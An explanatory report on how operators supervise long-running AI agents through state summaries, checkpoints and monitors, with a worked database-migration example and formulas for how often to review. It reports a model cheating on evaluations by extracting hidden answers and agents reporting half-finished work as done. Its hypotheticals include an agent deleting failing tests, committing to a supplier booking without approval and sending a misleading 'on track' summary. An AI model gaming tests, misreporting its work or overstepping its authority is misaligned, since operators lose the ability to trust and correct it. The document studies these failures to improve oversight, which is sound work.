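# State Summaries and Checkpoints for Supervising Long-Running AI Agents

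## Why operators of long-running agents depend on reports

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, over hours or days, mostly without a person watching. Companies use such agents to write and repair software, run machine-learning experiments and manage projects. The agent's operator is the person who supervises it and can correct or stop it. The run usually leaves a complete record, called the trace, of every message, tool call, result and file, but the trace is far too long for the operator to read as it grows. Operators therefore rely on state summaries, which are short reports of what the agent takes to be true at one moment, what it plans to do, what it has changed, and what commitments it has made for itself or its principal (the person or firm it acts for). A checkpoint is a point in the run at which the operator receives a state summary and can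 respond.

An operator who reads a one-page report instead of the full trace saves hours but doesn't see the events firsthand. Engineers and psychologists studied a similar tradeoff in the 1980s and 1990s, when automation took over running industrial plants and aircraft and left people to supervise it.

### How the agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model answers once and stops. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, uses the word "harness" for the software that lets a model take many actions over time. The harness runs a loop. It sends the model the goal, a list of tools (such as a command line or a web browser) and the history of the run so far. The model's output names a tool and the input for it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history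 and sends everything back to the model. An agent repairing a broken program might run the tests, open the file named in the error message, edit a line and run the tests again, taking one turn of the loop for each action. The loop ends when the model's output declares the task finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or text. The survey reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

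On each turn, the model has only the text that the harness sends it, and its context window limits how much it can take in at once. A long run outgrows that window. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers on the company's platform, warns that a three-month conversation will exhaust the window long before the project ends. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces older text with a summary, often written by the model itself, and the run continues. Compaction can let a task of thousands of steps run within a fairly short window, though Chen and colleagues note that summarising or discarding earlier material puts correctness at some risk.

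Compaction matters to operators as well as engineers. Suppose the operator told the agent at the start to leave a certain folder alone, and the compacted text omits this. The instruction is still in the trace, but it no longer influences the agent's next step unless the agent looks it up. Any state summary the agent then writes is based on the same shortened text, so it may omit the instruction too.

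Waiting causes a similar loss. According to Cloudflare, agents spend most of their time waiting for tool results, people's replies and approvals that can take hours or days, and the platform unloads them in the meantime. When an agent wakes, its line of reasoning is no longer in memory. Cloudflare's guide describes three ways to rebuild it: replay the whole conversation, store a short note before going idle (what the agent is waiting for, what to do on success, what to do on failure), or keep a structured plan and resume at the current step. It recommends the plan as the most robust. This is a vendor's engineering advice, given without measurements, but it does show that long-running agents already rely on summaries of their own earlier work.

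Chen and colleagues list the typical failures on long tasks: the agent loses track of an earlier decision, reports a half-finished job as done, or drifts from its goal. These failures may not produce an error message, so somebody has to notice them.

### How long the tasks have become

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which the model succeeds with a given probability. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which concern software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and times them. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks grow longer. If h is the task length at which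 the curve predicts success half the time, and β describes how steeply the curve falls, then the length at which it predicts success with probability p is, in the formula that METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling assumptions:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% reliability horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

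Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. The measurements then became hard to use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's June estimate for that model ran from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how the evaluators counted runs in which it cheated. In one such run, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer (METR, 2026). METR did not regard any of these figures as a reliable measure of what the model can do.

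*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, presents evidence on public models from a revised set of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The summary also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

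The time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR states that it is not the time for which an agent can safely run alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a 12-hour task in an afternoon. The longest estimates are also imprecise. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until the autumn, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. Lee reports that the interval around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted in late November, found that plausible errors in the human times could move any horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly changed the doubling rate. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work, and METR (2026) found them 40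 to 100 times shorter on tasks in which the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, and agents do worse on it. By OpenAI's figures for its research staff, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents in October 2026 succeeded unaided on 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which he compares with the four hours on METR's chart for Mythos Preview. Naam is arguing a case, and he adjusted the OpenAI number himself (in the agents' favour), but the gap is in the direction METR's caveats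 suggest.

Agents now take on tasks too long for any operator to want to watch, and they often fail at them. A 50% horizon of 12 hours means that the model has an even chance of failing a 12-hour task.

### Why reading or approving every step fails

An agent that works four times as fast as a skilled person would finish a 12-hour task in three hours. If it takes a step every 20 seconds, the run has 540 steps. An operator who spends a minute on each step needs nine hours to read them all, which is most of the time the task would have taken by hand, and finishes six hours after the agent. The step rate and reading time are illustrative assumptions, but the operator would still be slower than the agent if either were halved. Most operators would also have more than one agent to supervise.

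Requiring approval for every action lets the operator keep up with the agent by making the agent wait. At two minutes per approval, the same 540 steps add 18 hours to a three-hour run, and two minutes is optimistic, since Cloudflare counts human approvals among the waits that last hours to days. Operators are also unlikely to examine the three-hundredth harmless command as carefully as the first. Approval still makes sense for a few rare, dangerous actions, but it does not work as a way to supervise everything.

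Even an operator with unlimited patience would have trouble checking an agent's work step by step, because a step often cannot be judged on its own. For example, if the agent deletes a folder of data at step 400, the data is lost unless the agent copied it elsewhere earlier, perhaps at step 120. Step 400 looks the same either way, so the operator needs to know the state of the work as well.

A monitor is a program or model, separate from the agent, that reads the trace and flags what the operator should see. It can keep up with the agent's pace, but the operator still depends on a report, now the monitor's account of the run.

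### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Research on the oversight of long-running agents is young. Chen and colleagues' first search, which was not aimed specifically at oversight, left 1,419 papers, only 10 of them in the category covering theories of failure, reliability and oversight. The older research on automation is much richer and provides terms for what an operator should get from a report.

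Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, set out the standard account of situation awareness in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She describes three levels, in which a person first perceives the relevant elements of a situation, then comprehends what they mean together, and finally projects what will happen next. When an agent is working on a shop's payment software, an operator at the first level notices that all the tests pass. At the second, she understands that they pass because the agent deleted the ones that failed. At the third, she foresees that customers' payments will break when the shop releases the new version on Friday. Endsley treats the decision that follows as separate, since an operator may understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly.

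Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervisors of automatic systems find such awareness hard to keep. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave that operator the tasks they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. The skills needed to take over fade with disuse. Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. She also argued that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, the operator cannot check them in real time and can only judge at a more general level whether the results are acceptable, much as someone reading a state summary does. Her paper bases its argument on existing studies of process control and flight decks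 and reports no new experiment.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey, either alone or with an expert system, a program that recommends choices by rule. Depending on the condition, the system offered advice, acted once the participant consented, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or made the decision itself. The experimenters then made the system fail and measured how long participants took to decide alone and how well they understood the situation. People who had worked under full automation decided more slowly after the failure and were less aware of the situation. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of control.

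The loss was mainly at the second level, comprehension. Participants had still taken in the information in front of them. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving someone else's solution. The size of the effect may not carry over from a simple laboratory navigation task to a day of software engineering, but the mechanism still looks relevant. The operator of a long-running agent also starts from a worse position than those participants, having been absent for most of the work.

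### Three things called a checkpoint

Software engineers, product designers and safety researchers use the word "checkpoint" for different things. Cloudflare's running example, an agent that manages a project over weeks or months, can illustrate each meaning.

A save point is a stored copy of a program's state from which a run can resume. Cloudflare's agent gathers what it needs for a task and stores a record marked "prepared". It then hands the task to a second agent and stores another record, marked "executed", when the result comes back. If the server crashes in between, the agent restarts from the last record. Engineers routinely call these records checkpoints, though no person reads them.

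An approval gate pauses the run until a person consents. Cloudflare suggests the project plan as a natural place for one. The agent shows the steps it intends to take, and the operator decides whether it should proceed.

An operator who reviews a state summary judges everything that has accumulated since the last report, including things that nobody would have thought to submit for approval. Suppose the same agent writes to its operator every evening. Tonight it reports that three of seven steps are complete, that it believes a faulty server is delaying testing, that it has promised a contractor an answer by Thursday, and that it has moved one deadline. The operator can correct the belief about the server, withdraw the promise, stop the run or leave things as they are. The agent does not have to wait for a reply.

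A single pause can serve all of these purposes if the agent saves its state, sends a summary and waits for approval before its next action. But a product may support one purpose without the others. For example, a product that advertises checkpoints may only let the operator roll back files, which doesn't show what the agent did or reverse actions such as sending an email.

### The argument for supervision at checkpoints

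The case for relying on reviews of state summaries has five premises:

1. A short summary can hold what the operator needs. Out of hundreds or thousands of steps, a selection of about a page is enough to decide whether the run should go on as it is.
2. The summary can arrive in time. It reaches the operator, on a schedule or because something in the run calls for it, before a mistake becomes too costly to undo.
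3. The operator will understand it. Someone who has spent the past hours on other work can read it and grasp what the facts mean and where the run is heading, which are Endsley's second and third levels.
4. The summary will be true. It agrees with what happened and leaves out nothing the operator needs, including whatever reflects badly on the agent's work.
5. The operator can act on it. A correction changes what the agent does, an order to stop does stop it, and the operator can reverse or contain the changes already made.

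Therefore, the argument concludes, supervision at checkpoints can replace continuous watching.

The conclusion holds only if all five premises are true at the same checkpoint. An accurate, readable summary is of little use if it arrives after the agent has sent the money, and a prompt but false summary is worse than none. Some of the premises are also hard to satisfy together. Shorter summaries are quicker to understand but leave out more, and more frequent summaries arrive sooner but give the operator more to read.

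For a given kind of task, checkpoints can replace watching the agent work if an operator who sees only the summaries catches and corrects the mistakes that matter at least as well as a real person watching would. That person's attention fades within the hour, and the trace grows faster than they can read it. A tireless observer who understood every step would be an unfair standard, since Bainbridge argues that no such person exists.

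## What a state summary contains: beliefs, plans, commitments and changes

A state summary contains beliefs, plans, commitments and changes. Each is easy to mistake for something that agents produce more readily, such as a log entry or a to-do list.

In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses an agent to move two million customer records from an old database to a supplier's new system over a weekend. On Friday at 18:00, the operator accepts a four-step plan. The agent will copy every record, run the supplier's validation (an automatic check that each record has the right format), rehearse a return to the old database in case the new system fails, and then propose a time for the switchover. The operator goes home and expects a report on Sunday evening.

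### Beliefs, plans and commitments

The terms belief, plan and commitment come from the philosophy of action, by way of computer science. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, used this idea to outline the design of an artificial agent. Because the world can change while the agent reasons, its existing plans limit what it still has to consider. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, described working systems of this type, including OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, desires are its objectives and their priorities, and intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. A state summary can usually leave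 out desires, because the operator set the goal. If the goal was ambiguous, though, the summary should include the agent's interpretation of it as a belief.

A belief is a statement about the world or the task that the agent acts on and that may turn out to be false. An observation is the result that a tool returned at a particular moment. For example, "The validation program found no errors at 04:40 on Saturday" reports an observation, while "The data are ready for the switchover" is a belief. The belief can be false even if the observation is correct, because the program checks only the records it receives. An operator who gets both can judge whether the observation supports the belief. Unstated assumptions also guide the agent's actions, but they don't appear in the summary. Rao and Georgeff allow for such assumptions even in their carefully specified agents, where a program may assume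 that its sensors are accurate and sometimes be wrong.

A plan is the course of action the agent has adopted for its remaining work, including the order of the steps, their purpose and the conditions under which the agent would abandon them. Bratman and colleagues distinguish a plan from a recipe, which the agent knows how to follow but may never use. A to-do list leaves out most of this information. For example, "Rehearse rollback; arrange switchover" does not show whether the agent will go ahead with the switchover if the rehearsal is impossible. The trace may not show the plan either, since an agent can have a plan before taking any step towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not opened the book.

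Plans are normally incomplete. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a shopper decides to pick up a book but hasn't yet decided which route to take or which credit card to use. A summary should therefore list the questions the agent has left open. It should also give the condition for abandoning the plan, which Rao and Georgeff call the termination condition, so that an operator can tell which unexpected events won't stop the agent. The part of OASIS that put arriving aircraft in order kept to its schedule until all of them had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time. A change in the wind alone did not make it start again.

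Rao and Georgeff use "commitment" for an agent's persistence with its own intentions. Operators need the word in another sense, which *Commitments for MAS* (the letters stand for multiagent systems) separates from it. *Commitments for MAS* calls persistence of this sort a psychological commitment, while one party, the debtor, owes a social commitment to another, the creditor. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* gives the usual notation:

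C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

A commitment is a debtor's promise to a creditor to bring about one condition, the consequent, if another, the antecedent, holds. If the agent books a switchover for Monday night, the retailer is the debtor and the supplier is the creditor. The retailer might promise to pay for the time of the supplier's engineers (the consequent) if they stand by at 22:00 (the antecedent). An intention to book is different because the agent can drop it at no cost and without telling anyone. The notation omits what it costs to withdraw from a commitment and when that cost rises, both of which would be useful to the operator.

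Some commitments arise without an explicit promise. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) distinguishes explicit commitments from implicit ones. For example, an agent that has sent a supplier a progress file every morning for two weeks may have led the supplier to rely on receiving it. If the agent lists only its promises, its summary will omit this commitment.

### Why a language model's beliefs are hard to read out

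Rao and Georgeff's design keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in three data structures that the program can update and query. They recommend this partly because it helps when the system has to communicate with people, though they don't claim that an agent must work this way. A programmer would report such an agent's beliefs by printing the belief store. The operator would then see the same entries that the program reads before it acts.

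A language model works from the text in its context window and its trained weights, and may have no separate list of what it currently holds true. When a harness prompts the model for the agent's beliefs, the model generates new text. That text may accurately describe the assumptions behind the agent's earlier actions, but this isn't guaranteed. Rewording the question may change the answer, and compaction may already have removed a sentence that an earlier answer depended on. A plan that exists only in the conversation can be lost or changed in the same ways.

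An operator can treat an agent's stated beliefs as claims that help to predict its behaviour and that later behaviour may contradict. Similarly, a manager learns a good deal by asking an employee what she thinks is going on and comparing her answer with what she does next, even though people, like agents, don't carry a printable list of beliefs.

Researchers faced a related difficulty when they designed languages for agents from different makers to exchange messages. Earlier work had defined a message's meaning by the beliefs and intentions of the agents involved. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999), Singh objected that nobody can uniformly determine these in agents of different designs, and proposed a social account of meaning instead. The same reasoning suggests that an operator can rely most on the parts of a state summary that another person or program can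 check outside the model, such as a promise in an email or a missing database record.

A harness can also require the model to read a file of beliefs and plans before each stretch of work. The file then influences what the model does next, and an operator can change what the model reads by correcting a line in the file. The model may still act on something the file omits.

### Notes for the agent and briefings for the operator

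Engineers already make agents write such files, mainly so that the agents can continue their own work. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, compares the problem to a software project staffed by engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. In Anthropic's method, the first session sets up the project, creates a progress file called claude-progress.txt, and makes the first entry in git, a program that keeps every version of the files. Each later session makes some progress and leaves an update, so that the next session can work out the project's state from the progress file and the git history.

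Anthropic tried the method on a copy of its chat website. In the first session, the agent also wrote a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and marked them all as failing. Anthropic introduced the list partly because agents in later sessions had seen progress on a half-built application and declared the job done. The marks give each session a preset definition of "done". A stricter harness would let only a separate verifier change them. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic cautioned that the demonstration covered only web applications.

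Anthropic's tutorial *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a progress file that might track current status, completed tasks, failed approaches and why they failed, accuracy tables, and known limitations. According to the tutorial, the failed approaches matter most because later sessions will otherwise try them again. One sample entry records that the agent switched to Kvaerno5 after another numerical method, Tsit5, failed on a set of equations.

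That entry could save the next session hours of work, but it would not help most operators decide whether to intervene. The next session has the project's files open and is about to continue the work, so it needs file names, commands and dead ends. The operator has been away and needs to know how the work has affected customers, money and obligations. The difference is clearest for completed actions. Once the agent has booked the switchover, its next session has little left to do about it and needs only a two-word note, but the operator may urgently need to know that the agent made the booking.

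A more capable model may need fewer notes to itself, but an operator who has been away all weekend still needs a summary to know what happened in the run. In a later post on harness design, Anthropic describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. The engineers therefore cleared the whole context between sessions and passed a structured handoff to a fresh agent. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly stopped finishing early, so they dropped the resets and used compaction to manage the growing context.

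A design from Salesforce comes closer to serving both readers. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) arranges an agent's work in "levels" by time scale, from a tool call that takes seconds to a goal that takes a week. Each level has a file of limited length that summarises the level below, so a person at the top reads a summary of summaries. Each time the session that directs the work wakes, called a "tick", it reads the state files, applies preset rules, decides, acts and writes the new state back. The harness prevents the session from ending until it has written the new state.

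Several rules keep these files usable:

- The agent rewrites a state file in place, so that the file describes the present. A separate journal, to which the agent can only add, preserves the history and takes precedence if it is newer.
- Every number in a state file names the file it came from.
- The human's answers go into a record of standing decisions, which the agent reads at every waking.
- Requests for a human decision, warnings from monitors and verdicts that an experiment should stop travel upwards uncompressed, because they are "the ones compression would hide".

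These rules would improve a briefing for a person too. A reader who doubts a figure knows where to look it up and can see from the standing decisions what the human has already settled. If the operator in the migration had told the agent not to delete customer data without asking, that instruction would survive every compaction, though the model could still misapply it.

Nijkamp and colleagues tested the architecture on a ten-day attempt to reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and reward. A person checked in once a day. The agent woke 211 times, lost its context 47 times and resumed from the files each time. It escalated about 25 matters, ran roughly 40 experiments and reproduced the result. The authors call this an existence proof because it was a single deployment. They did not compare it with a version without the files. They report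 on whether the agent kept track of the work, but not on how well the person checking in understood it.

### Changes and the baseline

A change is a difference between the current state and the baseline, the last state the operator read and accepted. The state includes files, records, money and permissions, as well as the agent's beliefs, plan and commitments. For example, it is a change if the agent thought the supplier's system was reliable on Friday and now thinks it is unreliable.

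A log records events, which don't correspond one to one with changes in state. An agent that creates a temporary file and then deletes it adds two entries to the log but leaves the state as it was. One edit to a copying script adds a single entry but can leave thousands of customers out of the new database. If another team alters the old database, the state changes, but the agent's log may have no entry for it.

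Most reports cover only what has changed since the previous report. This is simpler for the agent, but an operator who misses one report can miss important changes. Suppose the migration agent also reports on Saturday evening that it has left out 14,000 customer records, but the operator doesn't open the message. Sunday's report covers only the work done since Saturday, chiefly the booking, so the operator reads an accurate report and never learns about the missing records. If the agent instead reported changes since the state the operator accepted on Friday, Sunday's report would still include the missing records.

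An operator who opens every report can still miss a gradual change. Imagine a longer migration in which the agent each night excludes another 1% of the remaining records as unusable, and says so. The operator finds 1% tolerable every evening. After n nights the agent has excluded this share of the original records:

1 − 0.99^n

After 12 nights, the share of customers lost is 11.4%, or about 227,000 of the two million, although no single report mentioned more than 20,000. An operator who would have refused to lose 11% of the customers never saw that figure. The numbers are invented, but two studies that Nijkamp and colleagues cite found that agents do lose sight of their goals over long tasks. A report that covers only the latest step is poorly suited to revealing this.

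A baseline prevents this only if the operator accepts reports deliberately. If software treats a report as accepted once somebody opens it, the baseline moves every night and the problem returns. Even an operator who deliberately accepts 12 small losses moves the baseline 12 times. A summary should therefore also give the original figure for any quantity the instructions fixed, such as the number of records, the budget or the deadline, for example "1,773,000 of the original 2,000,000 records remain".

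A report of changes since an accepted baseline grows longer while the operator is away. It usually grows more slowly than the log, because it omits changes the agent has since reversed. After a week, the list could still be too long for a page, and the agent would have to group the changes or move some to a linked file.

### The weekend migration, reported twice

By Sunday evening the migration agent has taken about 900 steps. These eight matter most:

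| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sat 02:10 | Run the supplier's validation on 2,000,000 copied records | Failed: 14,000 records have no email address |
| Sat 02:14 | Compare two repairs: invent placeholder addresses or skip the records | Chose to skip, because messages to placeholders would bounce |
| Sat 02:16 | Edit the script to skip records with no email address, clear the new database and copy again | 1,986,000 records copied by 04:31 |
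| Sat 04:40 | Run the validation again | Passed: 0 errors |
| Sat 04:52 | Try to rehearse the return to the old database | Failed: no test server free until Monday |
| Sun 09:05 | Email the supplier to ask for the earliest switchover | Sent |
| Sun 11:32 | Read the supplier's reply | Offer of Monday 22:00; free to cancel until Monday 12:00, £6,000 afterwards |
| Sun 11:34 | Email the supplier to accept | Sent |

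A poor summary of the run might read:

> The migration is on track. All records now pass validation after a minor fix to the copy script. Switchover is scheduled for Monday at 22:00. The next steps are final checks and go-live.

Most sentences in this summary are defensible on their own. All the records in the new database pass validation, and the edit to the script was small. But the operator would not guess from "all records" that 14,000 customers are missing, or from "is scheduled" that the agent accepted the time on the company's behalf when the plan was only to propose one. The summary also omits the failed rehearsal and the deadline for cancelling. An operator who reads it on Sunday evening has no reason to act before noon on Monday, when withdrawing begins to cost money.

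A better summary takes up more room:

For example, an agent moving 2,000,000 customer records to a new database might write a summary on Sunday at 18:00 that compares its progress with the plan the supervisor accepted on Friday at 18:00. The summary first lists the decisions the supervisor must make by Monday at 12:00, which are whether 14,000 missing customers should be in the new system and whether the switchover should go ahead. Under changes, it records that the new database holds 1,986,000 records (copy log, Sat 04:31). The agent left out the 14,000 customers because they have no email address and the supplier's validation rejects them, but the old database still has every record. The agent has not rehearsed the return to the old database because no test server is free until Monday. Under beliefs, the summary lists that the copied records meet the supplier's format (validation report,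 Sat 04:40) and that leaving out the 14,000 is safe only if nobody needs them in the new system, which the agent has not checked. Under commitments, it records that the agent accepted a switchover on Monday at 22:00 without asking the supervisor first (email to supplier, Sun 11:34), and that cancelling is free until Monday at 12:00 and costs £6,000 afterwards. The plan is to rehearse the return on Monday morning and switch over at 22:00 unless the rehearsal fails. The agent considered placeholder email addresses for the 14,000 but rejected them because messages would bounce.

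This version is under 200 words and gives the operator the facts needed to stop the switchover while that can still be done without loss. It supports the premise that a page can be enough, but it is a favourable case because whoever invents an example knows in advance which eight steps matter. An agent that regarded the script edit as routine could easily leave it out. The "changes" part gives some protection, because the harness can count the records in both databases and insert the difference without relying on the model to include it.

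### Rejected options, omissions and unspoken beliefs

Some things an operator may need to know, such as options the agent rejected, do not fit easily under the four headings. A rejected option has changed nothing, binds nobody, and is no longer part of the agent's plan. Listing every such option would bring back much of the length of the trace. A summary can reasonably include one if the operator might have chosen differently and would soon find it hard to change course, though this does not settle how prominently to display it. Using placeholder addresses is a borderline case. Few operators would want them, but one sentence saying the agent rejected them spares the operator from suggesting them.

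Options that the agent never weighed are harder to report. Bratman and colleagues describe a design in which a filter removes options that conflict with existing plans before the agent deliberates about them, unless an option is striking enough to trigger an override. They point out that an observer may be able to tell that the agent would have changed its plan if it had considered a removed option. Suppose the migration agent has settled on passing the validation as it stands. Asking the supplier to make the email field optional conflicts with that plan, so such a filter could discard the idea before the agent considers it. The agent would then have no rejected option to report, but the operator may still think of asking the supplier if the summary explains that missing email addresses caused the failure.

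A log usually has no entry for an action the agent didn't take, and the number of such actions is unlimited. A summary can report an omission when there is a baseline to compare the work against, such as an accepted plan, an instruction or a promise. The good summary mentions the missing rehearsal because the Friday plan included it. If nobody had thought of a rehearsal on Friday, a comparison with the baseline would not have revealed its absence. The operator can prevent some of these gaps by adding ordinary precautions to the plan at the start, when they are easy to list.

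The agent never writes in the trace that customers without email addresses are unimportant, and it may not have held that belief in any form a program could retrieve. But its edit to the script makes sense only if the company can do without those customers in the new system. The agent or a monitor can look for such assumptions by asking what would have to be true for an action to be right. The answer is a reconstruction, and there may be several candidates. For example, the agent might have thought the records were duplicates, or planned to add them later. The good summary therefore states the assumption as a condition ("safe only if") and does not claim to reveal what the agent thought. If the agent fails to identify the assumption, a plain report of the change still gives the operator a chance to do so. A longtime employee of the retailer may know at once that the 14,000 people without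 email addresses are the ones who order by phone.

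## Scheduled checkpoints and how often to hold them

The better summary of the record migration reached the operator 18 hours before cancelling the switchover began to cost money. It would have been of little use on Monday afternoon. The simplest way to get a summary to the operator in time is to decide in advance when the agent will send one.

### Clock time, steps and milestones

Checkpoints at fixed times suit the operator, who can set aside ten minutes at nine each morning. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces configuration text for an agent that relies largely on the clock. The agent checks email and the calendar two to four times a day, runs some jobs at exact times, and contacts its user after more than eight hours of silence. But elapsed time is a poor measure of how much an agent has done. The migration agent took five of its eight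 important actions within three hours on Saturday morning, while an agent waiting for a reply may do nothing between daily reports.

Scheduling checkpoints by step count follows the agent's activity more closely. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives the instructions for a supervisor role in Station, a research environment for AI agents. The supervisor exchanges messages with each agent every 10 ticks (the environment's count of turns), or every 20 if the agent has tenure. At each meeting, the agent reports what it has accomplished since the last one and what it intends to do before the next. But steps differ greatly in importance, and this kind of schedule counts opening a file and accepting a supplier's contract as one step each. And if the agent spends a weekend waiting for an answer, no report is due, even if a deadline passes.

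A milestone, such as a finished copy of the database, gives the operator something complete to judge. However, an agent that gets stuck never reaches the milestone, so it never reports. The agent also usually decides whether it has reached the milestone, and agents sometimes declare half-finished work done. The operator doesn't learn of any promises the agent makes along the way until it reports.

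An operator can cover most of these gaps by combining the rules, so that a report is due at the next milestone, after 200 steps or after eight hours, whichever comes first. If eight hours pass without a report, the operator also knows that something has gone wrong, possibly with the agent itself.

### Deriving the best interval

Whichever unit the schedule uses, someone has to choose how many units pass between checkpoints. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for calculating how long the supervisor of a process should wait between looks to get the highest payoff, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls each time. A much simpler model is enough to show what the choice depends on.

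Suppose each review costs the operator r minutes. Divergences, which are gaps between the run and what the operator instructed, accepted or expected, begin at an average rate of λ per hour. Each one does damage that takes c minutes to repair for every hour it continues. If the operator holds a review every T hours, and every review catches and stops whatever has gone wrong, the cost in minutes per hour of running time is:

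r/T + λcT/2

Reviews account for r/T. A divergence can begin at any point between two reviews, so on average it runs for T/2 hours and costs cT/2 minutes to repair. Since λ of them begin each hour, repairs account for λcT/2. Lengthening the interval saves review time but adds repair time, and the total is lowest where its slope, −r/T² + λc/2, is zero:

T* = √(2r/(λc))

In an example with invented numbers, a review takes 10 minutes, a divergence begins once every ten hours on average (λ = 0.1), and each divergence adds 30 minutes of repair work for every hour it continues. The best interval is then √(20/3), or about 2.6 hours.

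| Interval (hours) | Review time (minutes per hour) | Repair time (minutes per hour) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 36.0 | 36.4 |

The operator does not need precise estimates. An interval half or twice the best one raises overhead by 25%, and misjudging λ by a factor of four changes the interval by only a factor of two, because the interval depends on the square root of λ. But daily reports in this example would create almost five times the minimum overhead.

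Real reviews miss things. Let each review catch a given divergence with probability p, independently of earlier reviews. A divergence then survives 1/p − 1 reviews on average before one catches it, and each adds a full interval to the initial half. The 1/2 in the cost becomes 1/p − 1/2, and the best interval becomes:

T* = √(r/(λc(1/p − 1/2)))

With p at 0.5, the best interval in the example falls from 2.6 hours to about 1.5, and the total time lost rises from 7.7 to 13.4 minutes per hour. A more careful review could reduce that loss. If it took 20 minutes and caught everything, the total would be 11 minutes per hour, at an interval of 3.7 hours. The calculation also assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching a problem, which is optimistic. If the operator missed a problem because the summary left it out, the next summary may well leave it out too.

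### Young's formula for save points

Computer engineers have used almost the same formula since 1974, when J. W. Young worked out how often a long computation should store a save point. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive it from the time a computation loses to saving and to crashes:

T = √(2 × average time to failure × time to save)

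Under Young's formula, a system that fails once an hour on average and takes 30 seconds to save should save every 7.7 minutes. Young's formula is the operator's formula with c set to 1, since an hour of lost work takes an hour to redo. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, whereas a divergence continues until the next review, but the lost work and the divergence each average half an interval. According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), the average loss from a crash is half an interval for any statistical distribution of failures.

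The engineers' caveats apply more strongly to agents. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) warns that the formula assumes failures occur at a constant rate and are rare relative to the time a save takes, and that the rate may be hard to estimate for a particular machine. A data centre at least has records of its past crashes, while an operator who gives an agent a new kind of task has little evidence of how often it will fail.

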